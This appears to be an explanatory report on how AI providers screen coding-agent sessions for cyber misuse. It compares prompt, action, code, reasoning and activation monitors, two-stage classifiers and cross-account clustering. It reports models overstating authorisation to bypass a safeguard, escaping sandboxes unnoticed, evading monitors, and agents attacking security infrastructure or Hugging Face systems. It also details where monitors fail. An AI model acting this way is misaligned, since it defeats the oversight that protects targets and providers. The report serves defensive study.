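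OpenAI's larger disagreement with Anthropic was over the default for high-risk work. Anthropic blocked it for everyone who used Fable 5. OpenAI let any logged-in user do it under monitoring, and required those who did it often to verify their identity through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. This rule was better for an engineer who needed to prove just once that a flaw was exploitable, but also for an attacker who needed only one exploit. OpenAI could tolerate this more easily because GPT-5.3-Codex was much less capable than Fable 5. OpenAI has since become stricter with risky accounts.

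The card is also inconsistent about what the model itself should do. One passage describes a model trained to complete dual-use requests, while another describes a model that answers high-risk requests only as far as it can without giving high-risk information. Someone labelling examples would need to know which passage to follow.

The companies also classify some activities differently. Anthropic now allows any user to have an agent search source code for flaws, while OpenAI's taxonomy classed vulnerability research by agents as high risk without distinguishing source code from binaries. Anthropic rates scanning public systems as low risk, but OpenAI treated large-scale scanning as high risk. OpenAI's rule seems better for agents, because they can easily extend a scan from one network to thousands. OpenAI's access programme supported research into evading detection, which Anthropic's July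 list prohibited.

Other differences may be smaller than they look. OpenAI's programme lists malware reverse engineering among the work it supports, while Anthropic calls the same work benign. But Anthropic also lists malware analysis and incident response under its lowest level of verified access, even though its written rule permits both for everyone. This is probably because its classifiers still interrupt people who do this work, and verification reduces the interruptions. A programme's list of supported work is therefore poor evidence of what the company means to deny to everyone else.

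### What authorisation can settle

Anthropic holds that context separates legitimate high-risk work from harmful work, meaning who is doing it and under what authorisation. This is plainly right for work on a live system, where a break-in is a test only if the owner has permitted it. OpenAI similarly prohibits dual-use work that lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond it.

A session usually contains only a claim of authorisation, not proof of it. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and an honest tester would have typed much the same thing. If a screen gave credit for this claim, attackers would learn to make it. Models do not reliably question such claims either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also worked around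 a safeguard by overstating what its own user had authorised, so a statement of authorisation in the record may come from the agent rather than a person. An admission of harmful intent is better evidence than a claim of permission, because an honest tester has little reason to write that she intends to extort the target.

A provider therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation, and the user's identity is only part of it. Permission covers particular systems, actions and dates, so a certified tester with a contract for one bank has no right to attack another. Anthropic recognises this by requiring in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But a screening system can't use that confirmation to check which addresses the test covers. If customers supplied the agreed list of targets, software could settle much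 of the question by comparing the list with the addresses the agent contacts.

Checking authorisation helps a provider much less when there is no live target. A researcher can study a copy of a web server on her own laptop without anyone's permission, and so can a criminal. Both may end up with a working exploit, and the harm depends on what they do with it later, possibly without the agent. For this kind of work, a provider has to rely on the rules about capability and material, or know the user well enough to guess how they will use the results.

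A provider can also restrict what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if people get only a patch or a security alert and can't steer the model. For example, the company's Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos and proposes fixes. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. This suits a team that wants its own code repaired, but not a tester who must show that an attack works.

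### Actions and projects

Both companies' categories mainly describe single activities, although OpenAI concluded that a whole operation or campaign is a better measure of serious cyber risk than any single step. An attacker could get some help by splitting a campaign into steps that each count as low risk, which OpenAI's card lists as an under-studied risk.

A list of activities can miss projects like GTG-50029's search engine for stolen personal data. Anthropic's prohibited category covers taking the data from its owner's machines, but not building a tool to search it afterwards. The nearest entry is probably open-source intelligence, which includes identifying people and counts as low risk. Most of the project's sessions would have looked like ordinary database work and matched no entry.

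OpenAI's entry for chained exploitation treats a combination as worse than its parts, and a better rule for projects could do the same on a larger scale. A list of outside organisations, a file of leaked passwords and a program that tries the passwords on those organisations' login pages might each have an innocent explanation, but together they indicate an attack unless the organisations have agreed to it. A penetration-testing firm's projects would constantly match such a rule, so a provider would need to know which targets the firm had permission to test before using the rule to block work.

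## Choosing what the screen reads

A rule about combinations is useful only if the screen reads the parts being combined. A provider can screen the user's prompts, the agent's actions, a whole session, the code, the model's written reasoning or the activity inside the model. An attack that is obvious in one of these may not show up in another.

In a hypothetical project, a user asks a coding agent for a network inventory tool, which lists the machines on a network and the services each one runs. A week later, in a new session, she asks the agent to add a login check that tries a few factory-set passwords on every machine and records which ones work. In a third session, the agent runs the finished tool on a file of addresses. This is a sensible audit if she manages those machines, because intruders often get in through factory-set passwords that nobody changed, but otherwise it is an attempted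 break-in at every address in the file.

Under Anthropic's July categories, the project moved from low-risk to high-risk dual use when the agent added the login check. From then on, it mattered whether she had permission. No view can establish that, but the views differ in whether they would show the change in risk, and how soon.

### One prompt or one action

Screening prompts takes little compute because they are short, and blocking a harmful one stops the agent before it has done anything. Prompt screening works fairly well when the user states a harmful aim. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose language models 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques. The models flagged about three quarters of these requests and 2 to 3% of benign security requests.

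The inventory user never states an aim. She asks for a list of machines, then for a check that many auditors recommend, and then for the agent to run the tool on a file, so the prompt doesn't include the addresses either. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that guard models (ready-made safety classifiers) labeled about 97% of the subtasks in their DecompBench benchmark benign when given each one in isolation.

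The agent's actions are better evidence, because they are what affects other people's computers. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine coding agents on 2,200 harmful requests that did not state their purpose. Checking every step caught significantly more of these requests than the agents' own refusals at the prompt, but still missed a non-trivial share. Having the agent's model predict its actions and their likely consequences achieved a good part of this improvement without running anything.

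A single action can still be uninformative. In the third session, the agent enters a command that runs a program called "inventory" with a file name as its argument. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) points out that scripts, build files and compiled programs may do more than their names or the command suggest. If the screen also reads the command's output, it will find a list of machines and the passwords they accepted, but by then the program will already have tried to log in.

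Reading actions alone may also become less reliable as models improve. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI test in which models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can do, while a screen read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, whereas earlier models stayed below 15%. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The screen caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complex operations. This is mildly encouraging for detecting intrusions, which usually take many steps.

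### The whole session

A screen that reads whole sessions would see the agent open the old inventory code, write the login check and test it. In the third session it would see the results, and also the addresses if the agent opens the file. It would also see the user's next request, which may be the best clue. An administrator will probably want a list of machines to fix, while an intruder will want to log in and look around. But the screen would not see requests from earlier sessions unless the provider had connected the sessions.

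*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared screens that read one message at a time with screens that read the conversation so far, using attacks that a user had split into innocuous requests. All nine language models that ran both versions did better when they read the conversation. With Google's Gemma 4, for example, the AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.96. AUC is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random benign one, and guessing would score 0.5.

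The main drawback of rereading the whole session after every action is the computation it takes. If a session has 300 actions of similar length, this screen reads about 150 times as much text as one that reads each action once. A provider can reduce the computation by reusing earlier results or checking less often. OpenAI used a monitor to look for misbehaviour by the model itself in all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost".

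Having the screening model reason longer is harder to justify. Pramod and colleagues tested four prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. On Gemma 4, reasoning made the screen's output 49 to 80 times as long and raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.04. On Qwen3.6, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long and every result slightly worse.

### The code as it accumulates

The code is the plainest evidence of what a tool does. A screen that read the inventory program's code after the second session would find a loop that tries passwords, however the user had described it. It would find the same loop in the third session, even though nobody mentions passwords then. Details in the code can also hint at the tool's purpose. An auditor's tool will probably limit its attempts to avoid locking people out of their accounts, and write a report for whoever has to fix the machines.

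The addresses may be in a file that never becomes part of the code. The project is on the user's computer, so the provider sees only what the agent reads or writes. If the user runs the finished tool herself, the third session never takes place, and the provider's last chance to notice anything is when the agent writes the login check. For projects that end in a working tool, this is a strong reason to read code as the agent writes it rather than wait for a suspicious command.

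Large projects contain too much code to reread after every edit. Reading only the changed lines takes much less computation, but it gives the screen only pieces of the project again. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which harmful work spread over several code changes got past screens that were simply given more of the history, while a screen that tracked suspicious build-up caught it. The adversary was the agent itself, so the result may not carry over fully to a malicious user. Still, it suggests that a provider would do better to keep a short description of what each program can do, and update it when the agent edits a file, than to give the screen more code.

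### The model's written reasoning

A model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. In the inventory project, this could be the most revealing text in the record because it might include the fact that the addresses belong to four different companies, which neither the prompt nor the command would show.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect such text to be informative. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which limits how much computation they can do before producing the next piece of text. To reason for longer, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. The argument applies only to long chains of reasoning, because a model can do short ones without writing anything.

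What counts as short is changing quickly. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI had models solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report on its tests, concludes that many of the properties that let a screen catch a model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

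Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, an earlier OpenAI article, called this lack of control reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade the company's monitors in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. AISI found a similar improvement, but the models had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words, and the institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

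*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and screening across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the task, so better control does not always mean worse screening. Training can also make reasoning less informative in other ways. The known causes already included training a model against its monitor and accidentally letting its reasoning affect its grades, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly chosen rewards. A provider would therefore have to test again with each new model.

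The trend is probably less damaging for offensive cyber use than it sounds, at least for now. Even a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning will need to write a good deal down during an intrusion that takes hours, as Zero Energy did. By contrast, adding a login check to an existing program takes very little thought. Written reasoning should therefore remain useful for catching long intrusions after it stops being useful for judging small coding requests.

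Most of this research is about whether a model will hide its own misbehaviour. In a misuse case, the model may have nothing to hide because it has accepted the user's story, as Claude did with GTG-1002. If the model writes that the inventory user is authorised, a screen should treat this as repeating her claim.

Hardly anyone outside the provider can read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what vendors disclose, reports that OpenAI gives outside callers only summaries of the reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit it by default. A company screening its own employees' agents would therefore have to rely mostly on prompts, actions and code.

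### Activity inside the model

As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. The probes required virtually no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

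Long sessions are harder for probes to screen. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes built to detect offensive cyber requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much.

Alfano and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI trained a probe for the company's Beam model on about a million labelled pieces of agent sessions. The probe keeps a running summary of what came before. They set it to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%.

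The comparison somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more of the benign pieces, 10.8% against 7.2%. When the researchers counted whole sessions, the gap nearly disappeared. The probe caught 94.1% of the harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. At this setting, the probe was mostly better at finding which part of a session was harmful. At a stricter setting, which allowed flags on only 1% of benign sessions, it also caught more of the harmful sessions, 80% against 65%.

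One of the test sessions resembles the inventory project. The user presented the work as routine offboarding and first had the agent list the machines. Neither screen flagged this step. When the user then asked the agent to overwrite a billing ledger beyond recovery, the probe flagged both the request and the agent's response, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. A similar probe would probably not react to the inventory tool at first but might react to the login check.

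With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics processor, next to the four that ran Beam, and by 4.8% without the extra processor. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions by real users. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, but it judged each session as a whole, while the probe checked every token and so had many more chances to be wrong.

Activations may also help detect harm that builds up gradually. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measured how far activations had drifted since the start of a conversation. In its tests, this measure was almost perfect at detecting harmful goals assembled from individually permissible requests.

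A provider has to train a new probe for each model release, because a probe works only for the model whose activations it was trained on. A probe also produces a score without an explanation, so a person or another model still has to read the session to find out what the user was doing.

### Flags that come too early

Most studies count an attack as caught if the screen flags it at any point. Pramod and colleagues at Oxford also looked at when the flag came. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 synthetic traces, which are records of an agent working with a user and tools. Some of the attacks come from users who split up a harmful goal. Others use prompt injection, in which something the agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that hijack the agent. The researchers ran 17 screen configurations on these traces.

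The harm window of a harmful trace opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one trace of 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from 25 to 68. The first message contained no evidence to justify a flag, and a flag at message 71 would have come after the data was sent.

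Each screen could flag at most 10% of the benign traces. On the split-up attacks, most of the screens then had a recall between 0.78 and 0.96, but they placed their first flag inside the harm window in only 0.14 to 0.50 of the harmful traces. These are four of the results with Gemma 4 as the screening model:

| What the screen reads | What it judges | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|
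| The agent's current message | The action in it | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| The whole conversation so far | The overall intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Passages that another model has quoted from the conversation | The quoted passages | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The two measures differ this much because recall counts a flag anywhere in the trace. Late flags were rare, so nearly all the difference came from flags before the window opened. The researchers inspected 21 of these early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, which means the label was late, and one had no basis.

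Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring method. The screen that judged overall intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which earned no credit. When the researchers counted only its flags on the agent's own messages, its score rose from 0.17 to 0.41. But they also chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance, Gemma 4's scores fell by about 0.12 on average.

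An early flag is better than a late one if it only prompts a closer look, but it is a poor reason to block someone. If a screen flagged the inventory tool in the first session and the user turned out to be an intruder, the flag would count fully toward the screen's recall, even though the screen would have had the same grounds for flagging an administrator.

The benchmark also tests whether screens respond to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. The researchers made copies of the harmful traces in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the screening models, the screens that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies, although the agent had done nothing harmful. The screen that judged overall intent flagged 82 to 99% with nearly every model. It often scored the refusal above 8 on a ten-point scale of maliciousness, apparently because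 a refusal to help with fraud still mentions fraud. A provider might want to know about these users, since they did ask for something harmful, but the flags use up reviewers' time on attacks that the agent has already stopped.

Asking the screen to judge the agent's actions seems worth doing in any case. It lowered AUC on the split-up attacks by less than 0.01 and raised AUC on prompt injection from 0.52 to 0.985.

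The early flags may partly result from these particular screens and labels. Alfano and colleagues timed their probe differently, comparing its first flag with the first piece of the session that their labels marked as harmful. The first flag fell on that piece in 56% of harmful sessions, on an earlier one in 10% and on a later one in 28%. A flag on a later piece may still come in time to prevent the damage, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

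The Oxford results are better evidence about how screens differ than about how many attacks a provider would catch. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and invented the new tool outputs, and Gemma was also one of the main screening models, although the screens ranked similarly with other models. Language models decided where the harm began in the split-up attacks, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of 40 traces checked. The tasks cover many kinds of harm and don't focus mainly on hacking. A 10% false positive rate is also far too high for a commercial service, and at 2%, five of the six main combinations of screen and attack type with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold.

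None of the 17 configurations read activations or a working code base, so the benchmark can't show whether those views would do better. A provider could find out by testing all six views on the same recorded projects, including some like the inventory tool for which the provider later learned whether the user had permission.

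## Checking a session while it runs

A provider can tolerate early or mistaken flags if each one only triggers a closer look, so most published designs pair a check that takes little compute with a more careful one. OpenAI described its version for GPT-6 Astra in the system card released with the model in September 2026. Some details may have changed since then, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

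### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first trained Astra to refuse requests that its policies disallow. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI's safety training has also included simulated agent tasks that teach the model to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. A convincing cover story can still get past this training, as GTG-1002's did.

The next layer can stop harmful output even when the model has decided to help. It uses what OpenAI calls activation classifiers, which are probes like those Alfano and colleagues tested. They detect internal activity suggesting that the model is about to produce something harmful. When a classifier fires, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest. Otherwise, the output resumes. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July and pauses output this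 way only for higher-risk uses.

All conversations also go through a two-stage screen, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes a small share to a slower, more thorough model. OpenAI's first stage checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. It uses several classifiers, some of which use activations, and content flagged by any of them goes to the second stage. The second stage is a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to apply its taxonomy of risky work. It blocks responses in high-risk categories, which for users without verified access include large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits.

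In the inventory project, the first stage would probably flag all three sessions, because scanning a network and testing passwords are security work. The outcome would depend on how the reasoner classified the login check. Even if the reasoner allowed the check, repeated flags might still lead OpenAI to review the account.

### Why two stages cost less than one

Suppose a provider handles a million exchanges a day and a careful screening model costs $1 per thousand exchanges. Screening everything with that model costs $1,000 a day. If the provider first runs a classifier that costs a third as much and passes 10% of exchanges on to the careful model, it pays $333 for the first stage and $100 for the second, or $433 a day. If the first stage is instead a probe, which costs almost nothing, and it passes on 5.5%, the total falls to about $55.

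The volume and the price are illustrative, but the proportions come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who built both versions at Anthropic. Their version with the probe needed about an eighth of the computation, which matches the calculation. For one of Google's Gemma models, they estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

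If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e*, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

This is cheaper than using the second stage alone as long as *e* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the limit is two thirds. A general coding service should stay well below that, but a penetration-testing firm might not, because a classifier that flags anything about security would pass on nearly all of the firm's work. The two stages together would then cost more than the second alone. This is hardly a concern when the first stage is a probe.

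The saving can reduce recall, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. In February 2026, OpenAI set the first stage for GPT-5.3-Codex to catch at least 90% of security-related content. On a separate set of hard cases, the second-stage reasoner caught 77.8% of harmful or high-risk prompts and 88.8% of such responses. If the two stages missed cases independently, together they would catch about 70% of those prompts and 80% of those responses.

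For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the whole screen had a recall of 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on responses and 80.6% overall. The tests used difficult cases, including borderline ones and conversations from the company's own investigations, so the results don't show what share of real attacks gets through.

### Costs and errors at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for the model's output as it appeared. It added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of requests in ordinary traffic. An output can look harmless without the prompt that explains it, so Cunningham and colleagues switched to a classifier that reads both together. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, but screening took 50% more computation.

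The two-stage version with a probe reduced computation further, to about a fortieth of what the single classifier that read prompts and outputs together needed. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works better than either part because a probe and a text classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05%.

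That refusal rate probably wouldn't carry over to hacking. The researchers were screening for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers discuss at work, whereas programmers routinely handle passwords and vulnerabilities. OpenAI's screen for GPT-5.6 also did better on biology, with a recall of 94.8%. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* suggests a similar difference in false positives. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request if it was a biology classifier but not if it was a cyber classifier, because it says false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for.

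Google DeepMind's researchers tested their probes on cyber misuse itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they compared a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a screen. These are some of the error rates:

| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Benign security requests | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
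| Benign security conversations over several turns | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Single requests for help with an attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. It also disrupted fewer people doing security work, but it missed twice as many of the attacks that built up gradually. Missing those attacks is a serious weakness for screening coding agents, whose users can spread a project over hundreds of steps. The tests also covered only what users sent to the model, not what an agent did afterwards.

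They also combined their probe with the language model, but differently from OpenAI. The probe passed exchanges with low scores, flagged those with high scores, and sent only the uncertain ones to the language model. When it sent about 8% of cases to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. A high score from OpenAI's topical classifier isn't enough to flag an exchange, because it means only that the content is about security.

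Missing a quarter of the harmful exchanges would matter less if an attacker had to get past the screen many times. OpenAI makes this argument in the GPT-5.6 card, where it estimates that meaningful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If a screen had a 10% chance of catching each harmful turn, independently of the others, it would catch an attack with 50 such turns 99.5% of the time. The real figure could be far lower because the chances are not independent, and a cover story that misleads the screen once will probably mislead it again. OpenAI therefore concentrates its adversarial testing on jailbreaks that work across many requests.

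### What to do with a flagged session

The simplest response is to withhold the output. In a chat, the user loses one answer, but a coding agent may be interrupted halfway through changing forty files. Customers who call Fable from their own software get an ordinary reply with a stop reason, unless they have set up a switch to another model. Their program has to recognise the stop reason and leave the work in a usable state.

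In its own products, including Claude Code, Anthropic automatically switches blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, and the conversation stays with Opus. The user can return to Fable, but the original request is still in the conversation history and may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic also checks the files, search results and stored notes that the model reads, so the screen can block a request because of something the user never typed, such as a sample exploit in a repository they opened.

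Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure from the June 2026 launch that fewer than 5% of sessions switched for any reason, including biology and chemistry. That average is a poor guide to security staff's sessions, because Anthropic tells them to expect frequent switches.

Switching to a weaker model disrupts an innocent user less than a block does, and it withholds only what the stronger model adds. It does little to stop attackers who need only ordinary techniques, like those in Anthropic's September report, so the safeguards on the weaker models still have to catch them. Anthropic has since given Opus 5 and 5.5 their own classifiers, which block a narrow set of requests or send them to a weaker model.

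OpenAI has moved from automatic switching towards giving the user a choice. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it routed some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. To limit the inconvenience, ChatGPT and Codex let users easily retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Anthropic's users can get a similar choice by turning off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses when a request is blocked, and the user can reword the request or send it to another model.

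A provider can also let the session continue but try to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier flags a user as possibly trying to write malware, the company can add to the model's existing instructions. An honest user may hardly notice, but the safeguard again depends on the judgement of the model that the screen was supposed to check.

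Asking the user is a poor response to suspected misuse unless the provider can check the answer, for example against a list of agreed targets.

### Holding output or checking alongside

A provider can't take back text the user has already received or undo a command the agent program has already run. It is therefore safest to hold every output until a check has cleared it, but the delays add up. If a careful check takes two seconds (an invented figure) and a session has 300 actions, holding all of them adds ten minutes. If a probe flags 5.5% of the actions and the system holds only those, the delay is about half a minute. This difference explains why OpenAI's activation classifiers release output until something looks wrong.

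This arrangement needs a first check that keeps up with the model as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues' probe produces a score at every token, without waiting for the response to end. The researchers average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not stop a session. They also trained the probe so that it can treat a harmless beginning as harmless, even when the exchange later turns harmful. Some output can still escape before the score rises. Anthropic's billing rules for Fable cover this case by charging customers for whatever the model sent before a block in the middle of a response.

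The alternative is to let the agent keep working while a check runs, and to stop the session if the check finds something. This adds no delay, but some harmful actions may go through first. The damage they do depends on the attack. A check that runs five minutes behind could prevent nearly all of an intrusion that takes hours, as Zero Energy did, but it would be too late to stop an agent that overwrites a billing ledger with one command.

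For a coding agent, a reasonable compromise would be to hold commands that contact other machines or destroy data until they have been checked, and to check everything else while the agent keeps working. Tool calls have a fixed format, so simple software could sort many of them into these two groups. The software would have trouble with commands like the one that runs the inventory tool, unless the screen had kept a description of what the program does.

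Providers could review confirmed attacks to see whether their parallel checks are fast enough. For each attack, they could count the actions the agent completed after its first harmful step and before the system stopped it.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

An agent can also cause harm that its user never asked for. For example, it might run into a permission error while fixing a program and get around it with an administrator's password it found on the machine. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for such behaviour when customers use Astra. The monitor reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning and actions, and looks for signs of actions the user didn't intend, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes.

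This monitor can't replace a misuse screen. When GTG-1002's operators directed Claude to break into companies, it largely did what they wanted, so comparing its actions with its instructions would have revealed little. A misuse screen might flag the agent with the administrator's password, since the action resembles an intrusion, but it could easily wrongly attribute the intent to the user.

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI test of exploit writing called ExploitGym compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Based on its own retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

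OpenAI has since trained its models to respect limits more reliably. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI treats the monitor as a backup to this training.

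The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, and OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. When it detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to continue. Asking the user makes more sense here than in a misuse case, where an attacker could approve the action, because an honest user knows what she wanted the agent to do.

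Users don't get this choice when a task stops in OpenAI's API, the interface for customers' own software. OpenAI warns that the misuse screen and the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks that don't seem related to security. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. Customers with zero data retention, a contract under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and outputs, may not get a detailed explanation of why a task stopped.

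The monitor's coverage also depends on how the customer connects to the model. OpenAI does not use it on its Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. On the newer Responses interface, some customers send stateless requests, which have no lasting identifier linking them to a conversation. OpenAI still monitors these requests and can send alerts about them, but it can't join them into one trajectory (the full sequence of the agent's steps) or pause the conversation automatically. An agent that works for hours through stateless requests could make hundreds of them, each monitored separately. A misuse screen that relied on session history would have the same problem.

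## Connecting activity across sessions and accounts

Even a complete record of one session can't reveal a campaign split across several. Suppose someone using one account asks an agent to list the services that a hospital exposes to the internet. A user on a second account asks whether a certain login page has a known flaw, and a user on a third asks for help sorting a table of patient records. Administrators, testers and data analysts make such requests every day. But if all three requests concern the same hospital and none of the users works for it, someone has probably broken into its systems.

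A screen that judges each session separately might give these requests suspicion scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it blocks at 0.8, all three pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch them, but it would also block a great many honest administrators. Reading any one session more carefully won't help, because the missing evidence is the connection between the sessions. Anthropic had this problem with GTG-1002, whose operators spread their work over many accounts.

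### A screen that remembers other accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University describe a stateful screen, which stores information about earlier activity and evaluates new activity together with it. They designed the screen to work while sessions are running.

An ordinary screen reads each new request together with the session so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A second model, called an embedding model, turns the same text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts about similar things get similar vectors.

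The system then looks for earlier activity that resembles the request. It keeps past requests from all users in clusters of similar ones, and for each cluster it stores a centroid, roughly the average of the vectors in it. To compare the new vector with a centroid, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. If *e* is the new vector and *c*₁ to *c*ₘ are the centroids of the *m* clusters, the best match is

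*r* = max(*e* · *c*₁, *e* · *c*₂, …, *e* · *c*ₘ)

If *r* is at least a threshold *τ*, the request joins the cluster that produced the highest value, and the system updates that cluster's centroid to include it. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster. For example, with vectors shortened to two numbers, a request at (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.96 with a centroid at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 with one at (1, 0). If *τ* is 0.9, the request joins the first cluster. A much lower *τ* would group unrelated users together, and a much higher one would split one campaign across many clusters. The final version of the screen uses several related clusters instead of only the best match.

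Comparing each new request with cluster centroids, rather than with every stored session, makes the search fast enough for live traffic. Suppose a million stored sessions form 5,000 clusters. Each new request then needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the sessions would be far slower, because the work grows with the square of the number of sessions.

Each cluster has a list of its suspicious entries, without duplicates and ranked by score. The system adds up the *k* highest scores and flags the cluster for review if the total passes a threshold and each of those scores is above a separate minimum. Suppose *k* is 3, the total must pass 1.0 and each score must pass 0.25. The three hospital requests' scores add up to 1.2, so together they trigger a review that none of them would have triggered alone. A single request can also trigger a review if its score is high but not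 high enough for an outright refusal.

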